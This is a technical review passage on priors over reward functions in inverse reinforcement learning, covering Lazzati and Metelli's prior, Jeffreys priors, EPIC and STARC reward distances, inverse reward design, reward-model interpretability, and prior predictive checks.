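$$r(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s') \mid s,a\big] - g(s,a)$$

where $v$ is the value of each state and $g$ is how much worse each rejected action would have been. The hypercube limits $r$. The new set limits $v$ and $g$ instead, with $g$ between 0 and a constant $C_2$ for each rejected action, and $v$ between $-C_1 k_\pi$ and $C_1 k_\pi$ in each state. The factor $k_\pi$ depends on the policy, and it is what makes the volumes equal.

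To see how, let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the policy $\pi$. Converting $v$ and $g$ into rewards stretches or shrinks volumes by a factor of $|\det(I - \gamma P_\pi)|$. The volume of reward functions that make $\pi$ optimal is therefore

$$|\det(I - \gamma P_\pi)| \cdot (2 C_1 k_\pi)^{S} \cdot C_2^{\,S(A-1)}$$

Setting $k_\pi = |\det(I - \gamma P_\pi)|^{-1/S}$ cancels the determinant and leaves $(2C_1)^S\, C_2^{S(A-1)}$, which is the same for every deterministic policy. For soft-optimal and Boltzmann agents, fixed bounds on the two quantities suffice without this factor. If the constants are large enough, the new set contains the whole hypercube.

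In the two-state environment with $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor $k_\pi$ is 10 for the policies that stay in the first state and about 3.2 for those that leave it. A state's value, positive or negative, can thus be up to three times as large under reward functions that make the agent stay as under those that make it leave. This is an implausible belief to hold about what an agent wants before seeing it act.

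### The average reward

A learner who wants the smallest average loss doesn't need to consider the reward functions one at a time. The total reward of a policy is a weighted sum of the individual rewards, so averaging over reward functions and then planning gives the same result as planning with the average reward function. Lazzati and Metelli find that, with their prior, this average has a simple formula for each decision rule. The formulas below leave out a shared constant and a positive scale factor, neither of which changes the ranking of policies:

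| Decision rule | Average reward for action $a$ in state $s$ |
|---|---|
| Optimal choice | 1 if the expert takes $a$ there, 0 if the expert takes another action, $1/A$ if the expert never visits $s$ |
| Soft-optimal choice | $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ |
| Boltzmann choice | $\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \max_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)$ |

The second and third rows assume that the expert visits every state. Because the bounds on $v$ are symmetric about zero, its average is zero and the shaping terms vanish, leaving only the average gap between actions. The second row is the $\log \pi$ obtained earlier by setting $v = 0$ in the soft-optimal feasible set. Fu, Luo and Levine had already considered this choice and found that it could lead to errors in new environments, so they added further assumptions. Lazzati and Metelli defend it as the best choice on average for a learner without such assumptions.

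This result depends little on weighting policies equally. In an appendix, Lazzati and Metelli allow arbitrarily unequal weights on policies while keeping the bounds on $v$ and $g$. Under optimal choice, the average reward in visited states is still 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the rest, and only the averages in unvisited states change. The learner therefore imitates the expert because $v$ is centred on zero, and one could accept that part of the method without deciding whether all policies should be equally likely.

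### What the grid simulations showed

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate their method on a 10-by-10 grid, where an agent can move in four directions or stay put. The new environment reverses the arrow actions, so "left" moves the agent right, and some runs also block certain cells. One expert moves right for a few steps and then stops. Another, used for the soft-optimal and Boltzmann rules, acts partly at random.

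They compare the learner with a mimic, which tries to match how often the expert visited each cell and took each action there. The two behave similarly because both try to repeat the expert's actions in the cells where the expert took them. But the mimic gives the most weight to the cells the expert visited most, while the learner weights all visited cells equally. When both start outside the expert's territory, the mimic heads for the expert's most visited cells and the learner heads for any cell the expert visited. When an obstacle is in the way, the mimic walks around it at a discount factor of 0.9. The learner goes to nearer cells instead at 0.9, but walks around the obstacle at 0.99.

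For comparison, they copied the expert's policy directly into the new environment, which could produce what they call quite meaningless behaviour. They also planned with a reward function picked at random from the feasible set, which produced behaviour that had little to do with the expert's. The learner looks sensible beside these two methods, but the results are only pictures of policies on a small grid, with no scores. The simulations don't give the experts a true reward function and measure how much reward the learner collects under it in the new environment, so we can't tell from them whether the learner did what the expert would have wanted.

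### How unbiased is the new prior?

Lazzati and Metelli prove that their priors are unbiased in the sense they define, but that sense is weaker than the word suggests.

The new prior depends on the environment and the decision rule. If someone locks door B, the set of allowed reward functions changes, and so does the prior over what the agent wants, even though a locked door is usually no evidence of what anyone wants. Lazzati and Metelli concede that this might seem odd, but reply that they don't assume the expert's reward was drawn from this prior. They use it as a "mathematical tool" for defining an average that treats all relevant policies alike.

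This reply answers the objection that nobody could believe the prior, but it removes the usual reason for minimising an average loss. The average is the loss the observer expects only if the weights are the observer's beliefs. Otherwise, the method has to be justified by how well it works.

A prior that weights behaviours equally in one environment can also weight them unequally in another. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, the agent first has two actions that both leave it where it is, and their prior makes each equally likely to be the better one. In the new environment, the second action takes the agent to another state, where it remains. With a bound of $C_1 = 1$ on $v$ and $C_2 = 2$ on $g$, their formulas give a probability of 1/3 that staying is optimal and 2/3 that moving is, in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. They prove that no choice of $C_2$ makes the two equally likely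 here. The method is meant for acting in new environments, so a guarantee that holds only in the old one is less useful than it seems.

If the expert's behaviour covers every state and there are no constraints, then under optimal choice the learner will repeat the expert's policy exactly in any new environment, whatever the transitions are. This is harmless in the original environment, because the expert's policy is optimal there. But suppose an agent in the three-room example goes Right and takes door A, and someone then swaps the rooms behind the two doors. With rewards attached to moves, the learner still takes door A, which now leads to room B. That is correct only if the agent liked the door itself rather than the room behind it. Most people would guess the room, but that guess is prior information of the kind Lazzati and Metelli set out to do without.

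For soft-optimal agents, equal volumes still don't make policies equally probable. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two doors and takes door A with probability $p$. Within the new set, the reward functions for each value of $p$ form lines of equal length, as the proof requires, but lines for evenly spaced values of $p$ are not evenly spaced. Going from $p = 0.50$ to $0.51$ changes the reward gap by 0.04, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 changes it by 0.70. A uniform prior on the set therefore gives the second interval almost 18 times the probability of the first. This prior is uniform in the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so in terms of $p$ it strongly favours decisive agents.

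### Indifference has no unique form

The indifference principle assigns equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to choose between them. In the three-room example, one observer might apply it to the four policies, two of which go Right, and conclude that Right has probability 1/2. Another might apply it to the three rooms, any of which could be the best, and conclude that Right has probability 2/3. The two observers would accept different bets on the agent's first move, even though both claim to know nothing about the agent.

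Each of these answers corresponds to a prior over rewards, and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's second model lets us find the one for equally likely policies. They consider it awkward to assume a formula such as Boltzmann choice, so they derive a distribution over rewards from a prior over policies and a prior on how close to optimal the agent's policy is. If the four policies are equally likely and exactly optimal, and rewards are otherwise uniform, room L is the best with probability 1/2, and A and B with probability 1/4 each. The expected reward is 0.125 for L and about −0.06 for each of the others. An observer who is neutral about policies must therefore suspect that the agent prefers L, the room that happens to have no neighbour.

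Both kinds of neutrality also depend on how the environment is described. Suppose a builder adds a second door from the start to the hallway. The agent can reach nothing new, but four of the six policies now go Right, so indifference between policies gives Right a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/2. Indifference between rooms still gives 2/3. Suppose instead that the builder only partitions room L, so that the agent must pick one half, and the observer gives each half its own independent reward. There are now four rooms to end up in, so indifference between rooms gives Right a probability of 1/2 instead of 2/3, while indifference between policies still gives 1/2.

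One advantage of the room-based answer is that its assumption is about what the agent wants. An observer can have evidence about whether the two halves of room L should have independent rewards, such as whether they contain different things. It is harder to judge in this way whether all policies should be equally probable, because policies result from both the agent's wants and its surroundings.

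Lazzati and Metelli's own results suggest that the hypercube's supposed bias is partly just knowledge of the surroundings. They show that if the transition probabilities are themselves uniformly random and the agent is a perfect optimiser, the hypercube gives every deterministic policy the same probability on average. For every environment that favours one policy over another, there is an equally likely one with the actions swapped. In the three-room example, an observer who didn't know whether Left or Right led to the hallway would likewise give each direction probability 1/2. The 2/3 appears when the observer learns the floor plan, and it is reasonable for a floor plan to change one's expectations about where people will go. (For soft-optimal and Boltzmann agents, the averages can remain unequal.)

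### Jeffreys priors and symmetry

Statisticians have long looked for rules that would make an uninformative prior independent of arbitrary choices. The best known comes from Harold Jeffreys, who proposed it in the 1940s. It sets the prior density of a parameter $\theta$ in proportion to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the data respond to a small change in $\theta$:

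$$P(\theta) \propto \sqrt{\det I(\theta)}$$

This rule gives the same beliefs however one writes down the parameter. An observer who applies it to the probability $p$ of taking door A, and another who applies it to the reward gap between the rooms, end up with the same prior. A uniform distribution has no such property, as these four priors for the agent with two doors show:

| Prior | Probability that the agent takes one door more than 90% of the time |
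|---|---|
| Rewards uniform from −1 to 1, with $\beta = 1$ | 0% |
| $p$ uniform from 0 to 1 | 20% |
| Jeffreys prior | 41% |
| Log-odds uniform, with $p$ between 0.01 and 0.99 | 52% |

The rule fixes the problem of units and scales, but it doesn't determine whether the probability of Right should be 1/2 or 2/3. For a soft-optimal agent in the three-room example, the Jeffreys prior gives Right an average probability of 2/3 if the observer will see which room the agent enters, and 1/2 if the observer will see only the first step. The prior over rewards therefore depends on what the observer will see, which can hardly affect what the agent wants. The rule also gives no useful prior for perfect optimisers, because a small change in their rewards almost never changes what they do, so the Fisher information is zero nearly everywhere.

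Another approach, associated with the physicist Edwin Jaynes, requires the prior to respect the symmetries of the problem. If swapping two things leaves the problem unchanged, they should have the same probability. In the three-room example, only swapping A and B leaves the floor plan unchanged. Swapping L and A changes it, because L has its own entrance and A shares a hallway. Symmetry therefore requires A and B to be equally likely to be the best room, but it allows any probability of going Right. To get 2/3, the observer must also assume that how much the agent likes a room doesn't depend on how one gets there. This assumption is plausible for many agents but could be false.

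Potential shaping is the most serious difficulty for Jeffreys' rule. A soft-optimal agent's behaviour carries no information about the state values $v$, so the determinant in the formula is zero. The observer can still use the rule for the policy, where enough data would overwhelm almost any prior, but has to find a prior for the state values some other way.

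## Why reward parameters do not reveal the behaviour they produce

People usually state a prior over rewards as a distribution over parameters, such as the rewards of the three rooms. It would be convenient if they could look at those numbers and see what the agent will do, but three steps separate the parameters $\theta$ from the behaviour:

$$\theta \;\longrightarrow\; R_\theta \;\longrightarrow\; \pi \;\longrightarrow\; \text{behaviour}$$

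1. The parameters determine a reward function. In the three-room example they are the rewards themselves, but in larger problems they are often weights on features. If a room's reward is $w_1$ times its warmth plus $w_2$ times its brightness, nobody can tell from $w_1$ alone how good any room is.
2. The agent turns the reward function into a policy by planning, so a reward far away can decide what it does now.
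3. The policy produces behaviour in a particular environment. The transitions, the starting state and chance determine which states the agent reaches, and so which parts of its policy anyone sees.

The environment affects behaviour both when the agent plans and when it acts. To find the behaviour distribution implied by a prior over reward parameters, one has to propagate the whole prior through every step from parameters to behaviour.

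### Four properties of the map

Suppose room L is worth 0, A is worth 0.50 and B is worth 0.49. A perfect optimiser goes Right and enters A.

Many parameter settings lead to the same behaviour. If we add 100 to every room, the agent still enters A, because it ends up in exactly one room and collects the extra 100 whichever it picks. (This relies on there being no discounting. With $\gamma = 0.9$, room L would be worth 100 at the start and A only 90.45, so the agent would go Left.)

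The map from reward parameters to behaviour is also discontinuous. If we lower A from 0.50 to 0.48, the agent enters B every time. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of rewards in language models, proves that such jumps occur wherever several actions tie for best. If an agent divides its choices equally among $m$ tied actions, an arbitrarily small bonus for one of them shifts $(m-1)/m$ of the probability to it, which is 90% for ten actions. Noise smooths the jump, so a Boltzmann agent with $\beta = 1$ would hardly change its behaviour in the hallway, but with $\beta = 1{,}000$ the change is again almost total. The agent loses very little reward by entering the slightly worse room, but an observer may care a great deal which room it enters.

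The same reward function can lead to different behaviour in different environments. Suppose B is worth −0.50 instead of 0.49. As long as A is open, the agent behaves as before. If someone closes A, its first move reverses, because L is now the better of the two remaining rooms. With B at 0.49, it would still go Right.

Finally, the map can take a lot of computation. Three rooms need only two comparisons, but on a 10-by-10 grid with five actions, the standard method updates 500 Q-values in each sweep. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes about 690 sweeps to shrink the initial error by a factor of 1,000, or about 345,000 updates for one reward function. Bayesian IRL has to compare many reward functions, and 10,000 of them would take over three billion updates if each started from scratch. A computer can manage this, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary.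 An environment with 100 on-off switches has about $10^{30}$ states, which is too many to sweep through even once.

### Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

Because of these properties, the distance between two sets of parameters is a poor guide to how much the resulting behaviour differs. Multiplying all rewards by a large number changes the parameters greatly but doesn't change the behaviour, while two very similar sets of parameters can rank policies in opposite order.

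Researchers usually evaluate a learned reward function by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out that this method can't distinguish a bad reward function from a training failure, and that it tests the reward function in only one environment. Suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward function ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as it should, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred place. Gleave and colleagues propose a two-step method for comparing reward functions directly, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

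The first removes potential shaping, the changes to a reward that leave the optimal policy unchanged. EPIC replaces each reward function by a standard version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are random states and actions from distributions that the analyst chooses. If someone adds a bonus for being in state $s$, the average reward for leaving $s$ rises by the same amount, and the formula subtracts it. The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard versions over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. It then converts $\rho$ to a distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$ between 0 and 1. Multiplying all rewards by ten does not change this distance, because correlation does not depend on scale.

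Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret. An agent that optimises $R_B$ when the true reward is $R_A$ loses at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

where $K$ is large if the optimal policies often make transitions that the coverage distribution makes rare. EPIC needs no knowledge of the transition probabilities, so the bound can cover environments nobody has seen. It is very loose, though. Take ten states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards between −1 and 1 and a norm of 1. With uniform coverage $K$ can be as large as 200, and the bound is then 32,000 times the distance. No policy can lose more than 20 here, so the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below about 0.0006. Gleave and colleagues do report that in their experiments the distance predicted how well trained policies performed.

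No matching lower bound holds in every environment. For example, if actions do not affect what happens, all policies are equally good and no reward function can cause regret.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, get bounds in both directions by tying the distance to one environment. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of measures that includes the distance used earlier for errors about the discount factor. It has three steps:

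1. Remove everything that makes no difference to the ranking of policies in this environment. One way is to fix any policy $\pi$ and replace $R$ by the expected value of $R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')$, where $S'$ is the random next state.
2. Divide the result by its size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

Suppose we replace one policy with another that $R_2$ ranks at least as high. The loss under $R_1$, as a share of the gap between the best and worst achievable totals, is at most a constant times the STARC distance between $R_1$ and $R_2$. For some such pair of policies, the loss is also at least another constant times that distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that any measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors, and that EPIC has neither.

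In the three-room example, a simplified version is to subtract the average of the three rewards, scale the result to length 1, and halve the distance between the two results. Starting from 0, 0.50 and 0.49 for L, A and B, five changes give:

| Change | Distance between parameters | Standardised distance | Room the agent enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 100 to every room | 173 | 0 | A |
| Multiply every reward by 10 | 6.3 | 0 | A |
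| Lower A to 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.018 | B |
| Lower B to −0.50 | 0.99 | 0.70 | A |
| Reverse every sign | 1.40 | 1 | L |

The standardised distance is a better guide to what is at stake, but it still doesn't predict the choice. Lowering A to 0.48 sends the agent to another room at a distance of only 0.018, because the original reward function rates that room almost as highly. Lowering B to −0.50 produces a large distance and the same choice. The distance reflects the changed ranking of L and B, which matters only if A closes. (Unrelated reward functions come out at 0.71 on this scale, since half the distance between two perpendicular arrows of length 1 is 0.71, and not at the 0.5 given earlier. Almost all reward functions are about that far apart, according to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*.)

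Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC measure, 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, an earlier measure that also uses the transitions. In a continuous simulation of a robot arm, they had to estimate the distance by sampling, and the results were less accurate. The distance between a reward function and a shaped version of it should have been 0, but the estimate was about 0.9 on a scale up to 2. The five reward functions they tried were still in the expected order.

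*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), which introduced DARD, objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those in the training data, where the learned values are inaccurate. Gleave and colleagues deliberately designed EPIC to include impossible transitions, since these may become possible later. Both have a point, because ignoring such transitions tells the analyst nothing about new environments, but including them means relying on values that no data support.

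All these measures also need a second reward function for comparison, and an observer doing IRL doesn't have the true one. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned reward functions with each other, reasoning that a large cluster of similar ones is more likely to be right. But methods with the same prior will also agree on whatever the data don't determine, so a cluster may only reflect that shared assumption.

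### Neural networks

When the reward function is a neural network, the parameters are its connection weights, and a single weight has no meaning on its own. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, does not change the function the network computes, so a layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ equivalent arrangements. A prior over the weights is even harder to interpret than a prior over the rewards of rooms.

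It is nevertheless far from neutral about functions. Take the smallest possible network, a single unit that decides whether a room is rewarding from two features, warm ($x_1 = \pm 1$) and bright ($x_2 = \pm 1$). It says yes if $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b > 0$. There are 16 possible rules for the four kinds of room. If the three parameters are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the rules have these probabilities:

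| Rule | Number of rules | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Always, never, or depending on one feature only | 6 | 1/12 |
| "Warm and bright", "warm or bright" and their variants | 8 | 1/16 |
| "Exactly one of the two", "both or neither" | 2 | 0 |

Larger networks can also represent the last two rules. Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018) argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that many kinds of deep network share this bias towards simple functions when their weights are random. The theory they drew on describes the form the bias takes if a map from parameters to functions has one, but doesn't prove that a given map does. They proposed that this bias explains why large networks generalise to new data even when they have enough weights to memorise their training data.

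Random weights amount to a prior in favour of simple reward functions, but what counts as simple depends on the network's inputs. If "exactly one of the two" were itself an input, that rule would be among the most likely. In the example above, a rule and its opposite always have the same probability, so this prior does not help distinguish an agent that wants warm rooms from one that avoids them. A simple reward function can also produce complex behaviour, as in chess. If the network computes actions directly, random weights favour simple policies instead, which is a different prior. Training changes the weights, so the probabilities for random networks do not necessarily hold for trained ones.

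### When a designer writes the reward

Designers face the same difficulty with reward functions they write themselves. They learn what a reward function does by trying it, and they can only try it in environments they thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that has to reach a target and should keep to dirt paths rather than grass. The designer's tests include no lava, so they give the designer no reason to penalise it, and the robot drives straight through lava when it appears later.

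Their proposal is that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the test environment $\tilde M$. If the true reward has weights $w$ on the features of the terrain, the probability that the designer writes $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)$$

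where $\tilde\phi$ is how much of each feature the robot encounters, on average, when it pursues $\tilde w$ in the test environment, and $\beta$ is now the designer's skill. Bayes' theorem then gives a posterior over $w$. Without lava in the tests, every possible weight on lava fits the written reward equally well. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, its posterior is therefore just its prior.

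The robot still needs a way to act on this uncertainty. Suppose it can reach the target by eight steps on dirt, each with a reward of −0.1, or by two steps on dirt and one on lava. The written reward gives lava a weight of 0, and the prior for the true weight is uniform from −1 to 1. A robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava, since the average weight is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst weights in a sample from the posterior. If the sample includes weights close to −1, the short route's total reward could be nearly −1.2, compared with −0.8 for the long route, so the robot walks around. If the prior had run only from −0.5 to 0.5, the short route's worst total would have been −0.7, and even the cautious robot would have crossed. The robot's behaviour therefore depends on the prior and its attitude to risk, as well as on which weights the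 inference identifies as uncertain.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to the features doesn't affect a robot that maximises expected reward, but it can change what a robot does when it plans for the worst case. In simulations, the choice of reference point made a substantial difference.

In small grid worlds, robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors agreed about every terrain in the tests but disagreed about lava, because the robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised. In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements of each cell and no label for lava. The method still worked well if the designer had fitted the reward to the raw measurements. All methods did much worse if a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target,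 because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

A cautious robot avoids everything new, even a pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will have to ask the designer questions. They also call planning a bottleneck, because to normalise the probability above, the robot must consider every reward function the designer could have written and work out the behaviour each would produce. One of their shortcuts is to treat the written reward as if the designer had given $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour it produces, then run ordinary IRL.

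*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to designers who write a separate reward for each test environment. The robot combines these rewards, assuming that each depends only on the true reward and its own environment. The designer no longer has to find one reward that works in every test environment, but the robot remains as uncertain as before about any terrain missing from all the tests.

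### Interpreting learned reward models

Developers of language models often use a learned reward function, called a reward model. This is a neural network that is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers and scores each answer to a prompt with a single number. A second model then learns to give answers with high scores. Several research groups have tried to find out what determines the score.

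When answers are very short, one can find out which ones a reward model favours by scoring them all. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open-source reward models to score every token, or word fragment, in their vocabularies as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They also used the models to rank over 7,000 things, people and concepts that internet users had ranked on a website. The average rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between two models was 0.55, meaning that they put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time. Between models and people it was 0.29, or about 65%, although the website's users aren't a representative sample. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first. Many of the high-scoring longer answers that the researchers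 found by automated search were ungrammatical strings that a reader of the training data would hardly have predicted.

Part of the difference comes from the starting language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten reward models with 54 prompts. Those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement and freedom relatively higher, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. This difference appeared even when the team trained both kinds of model on identical data. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and after 100,000 a similar gap remained between either model and one built on Qwen, a Chinese model family. The starting model acts rather like a prior, and someone who inspected only the human choices would miss its influence.

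Other work looks inside the network using sparse autoencoders, which re-express its internal activity as a large number of features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each has a recognisable meaning. *SAFER* (2025) selects features whose activity differs strongly between the answers people chose and those they rejected, and has GPT-4o rate how relevant each is to safety. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses the same technique to make the scores easier to interpret. A label shows what a feature responds to in the examples someone examined, which may not include the answers a model produces when it is optimised for high scores. Reward models' preferences can also change when someone rewords an answer without altering its meaning, a problem studied in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026). *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models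 favour or penalise answers for resembling the style of particular language models.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a reward model's scores by editing the answers it scored. Given two answers and their scores, the system names a behaviour that might account for the difference, such as giving a concrete example. It then adds this behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the first score should rise and the second should fall. The system then trains on explanations that pass both tests. Across three reward models, its explanations passed both tests 38–48% of the time after this training, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o without it. Accuracy at predicting which answer the reward model preferred was higher, at 82–92%. An explanation can evidently help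 to predict a preference without identifying a behaviour that moves the score in both directions.

Even perfect knowledge of the scores would not be enough to predict what the trained language model writes. In the standard theory, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues set out, training turns a base model into

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

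for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly training follows the reward. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the base model gives one of them 1% of the time. If the reward model scores that answer 2 points higher, the trained model gives it 7% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 99.6% of the time when $\beta = 5$. The reward model is the same in both cases.

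## Checking a reward prior before using data

Simulating agents from a prior over reward parameters shows how they would behave, which an observer can't see by inspecting the prior alone. Statisticians call this a prior predictive check. If most of the simulated agents behave in ways that no sensible observer would expect, something in the prior or the decision rule is probably wrong, and the observer can fix it before seeing any real data.

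### The prior predictive distribution

A Bayesian model has a prior $p(\theta)$ over its parameters and a likelihood $p(y \mid \theta)$ for the data. Together they give a probability to every data set that could turn up:

$$p(y) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

This is the prior predictive distribution. To sample from it, one draws $\theta$ from the prior and then simulates data with that $\theta$. In IRL, $\theta$ is the reward function (plus $\beta$, if unknown) and $y$ is a record of behaviour in some environment, such as ten trips through the three-room example. Simulating a finite record from the policy is the one step that the implied behaviour distribution does not include.

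In 1980, the statistician George Box based a method of criticising models on this distribution. His method needs data, because the analyst checks whether the observed data would be surprising under the model. *Comment* (2008), part of a debate on Bayesian model checking, separates two causes of surprise. The data may be surprising whatever the parameters are, in which case the likelihood is wrong, or some parameters may explain the data well but have hardly any probability under the prior. For example, if an agent in the hallway sometimes enters room A and sometimes room B, perfect optimisation can't explain this unless the rooms have equal rewards. If the agent enters room A 95% of the time, Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 1$ can explain it, but this requires a reward gap of 2.94, and the uniform prior from −1 to 1 allows at most 2.

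The version in common use today needs no observed data. The analyst simulates data from the prior and checks whether they look plausible. Few people have an opinion about the variance parameters of a complex model, but anyone who studies reading can judge simulated reading times, because they know that a word rarely takes two seconds to read. The method goes back to the "device of imaginary results", which I. J. Good suggested in 1950 and which Schad, Betancourt and Vasishth (2019) recommend to psychologists and linguists in *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science*.

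In *The prior can generally only be understood*, Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) ask, "Could this prior generate the type of data we expect to see?" Their main example is a survey of about 3,000 people, in which the share of daughters was 8 percentage points higher among the most attractive parents than among the others, with a standard error of 3.3. Under a uniform prior on the difference, there is a 99.2% probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls. But a uniform prior would also generate populations in which the groups differ by 20 or 30 points, whereas known differences in the sex ratio are mostly half a point or less. With a normal prior whose standard deviation is 0.1 points, the best estimate falls from 8 points to 0.007. They add that if the real difference were 5 points, the same sample would be large enough for a uniform prior to do no harm.

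Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017), in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, give an example of priors that fail this check. They model air pollution around the world using satellite estimates and 2,980 ground monitors. When they used vague priors of a kind that is sometimes recommended, the simulated pollution levels were impossible. Priors centred on the assumption that the satellite estimates are roughly right gave far more plausible data, although some simulated readings still exceeded 22,000 micrograms per cubic metre. They accept this because they think a good prior should be somewhat wider than the analyst's real expectations, giving some probability to extreme but plausible data sets and none to completely implausible ones.

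### Related methods

Three other methods also use simulation or vary the prior, and it is easy to confuse them with this check.

| Method | Does it need real data? | What the analyst finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Prior predictive check | No, except in Box's version | Whether the prior and likelihood together predict plausible data |
| Posterior predictive check | Yes | Whether the fitted model can reproduce the data |
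| Sensitivity analysis | Usually | How much the conclusions change with the prior |
| Simulation-based calibration | No | Whether the software computes the posterior correctly |

In a posterior predictive check, the analyst first fits the model and then simulates new data from the posterior. Suppose an agent visits the hallway 20 times and alternates strictly between doors A and B. A Boltzmann model with equal rewards exactly matches the total of ten visits to each door. But under that model, the chance of switching doors every time is about 1 in 500,000, so counting the switches reveals that the decision rule is wrong. Counting the visits to A would not have exposed the error, because the rewards were fitted to that number. Gabry and colleagues generally advise choosing a statistic that isn't closely related to a fitted parameter, since the check uses the data twice.

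Donald Rubin argued for the posterior version in 1984. *Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General, and Missing Data in Particular* (2011) points out that a model can fail Box's version because of its prior even when the prior has little effect on the posterior. This objection is fair when the data are plentiful and determine every parameter. In IRL, however, the data never update part of the prior, and a posterior predictive check can't detect a problem with that part. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) treats the prior as potentially testable because it is connected to the data, but a prior over the state values of a soft-optimal agent has no such connection while the environment stays the same.

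Sensitivity analysis, as *Variance Deltas for Visualizing and Explaining Posterior Uncertainty* (2026) describes much of the earlier work on it, studies how an inference changes with choices such as the prior. The earlier comparison of three priors for the unopened room D was a small sensitivity analysis, and it didn't settle which of them is plausible. (Schad and colleagues use "model sensitivity" for something else, namely how well the data recover the parameters.)

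Simulation-based calibration tests the computation. One draws parameters from the prior, simulates data, runs the inference and records where the true parameters fall within the posterior. Averaged over many rounds, the posteriors must add up to the prior again:

$$p(\theta') = \iint p(\theta' \mid y)\, p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, dy\, d\theta$$

If they don't, the software or the approximation is at fault. In the earlier example, where only the difference between two rewards is well measured, the approximation that treats the rewards as independent would fail, because its 95% intervals would contain the true reward only 22% of the time. But the equation holds for every proper prior, even one under which every agent is indifferent to everything, so Schad and colleagues stress that passing this test doesn't help in choosing a prior.

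### Steps for a reward prior

For a prior over rewards, the check has six steps:

1. Choose some summaries of behaviour and write down which values would be plausible.
2. Draw a reward function from the prior, along with $\beta$ and anything else that is unknown.
3. Compute the policy that the decision rule gives for this reward function in a chosen environment.
4. Simulate a record of behaviour about as long as the real one will be.
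5. Compute the summaries, and repeat from step 2 many times.
6. Compare the results with the plausible values, and revise the model if too many fall outside.

Step 1 comes first because almost any result can look reasonable once somebody has seen it. For their reading study, Schad and colleagues set thresholds that classed times below 50 milliseconds or above 2,000 milliseconds as extreme. A few extreme values are acceptable, but a large number means that the prior or the model needs adjusting. They consider choosing good summaries "more an art than a science", and suggest that critics of an analysis can express an objection as a summary they expect to look wrong. For instance, someone who suspects that a reward prior favours keeping options open could check what share of the simulated agents in the three-room example go Right.

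The results also need careful plotting. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* that many common plots mislead when their implicit assumptions are false. For example, a smooth density curve is a poor way to display choice probabilities that pile up at 0 and 1, because it blurs the two spikes and may extend below 0.

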